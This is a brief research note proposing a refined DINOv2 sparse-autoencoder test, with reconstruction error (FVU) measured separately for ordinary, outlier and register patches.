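The DINOv2 test needs more images and a separate score for ordinary patches. Varma and colleagues already train separate SAEs for ordinary patches, outlier patches and registers. Measuring content FVU with the same split would show whether ordinary patches are really harder to reconstruct in the register model.
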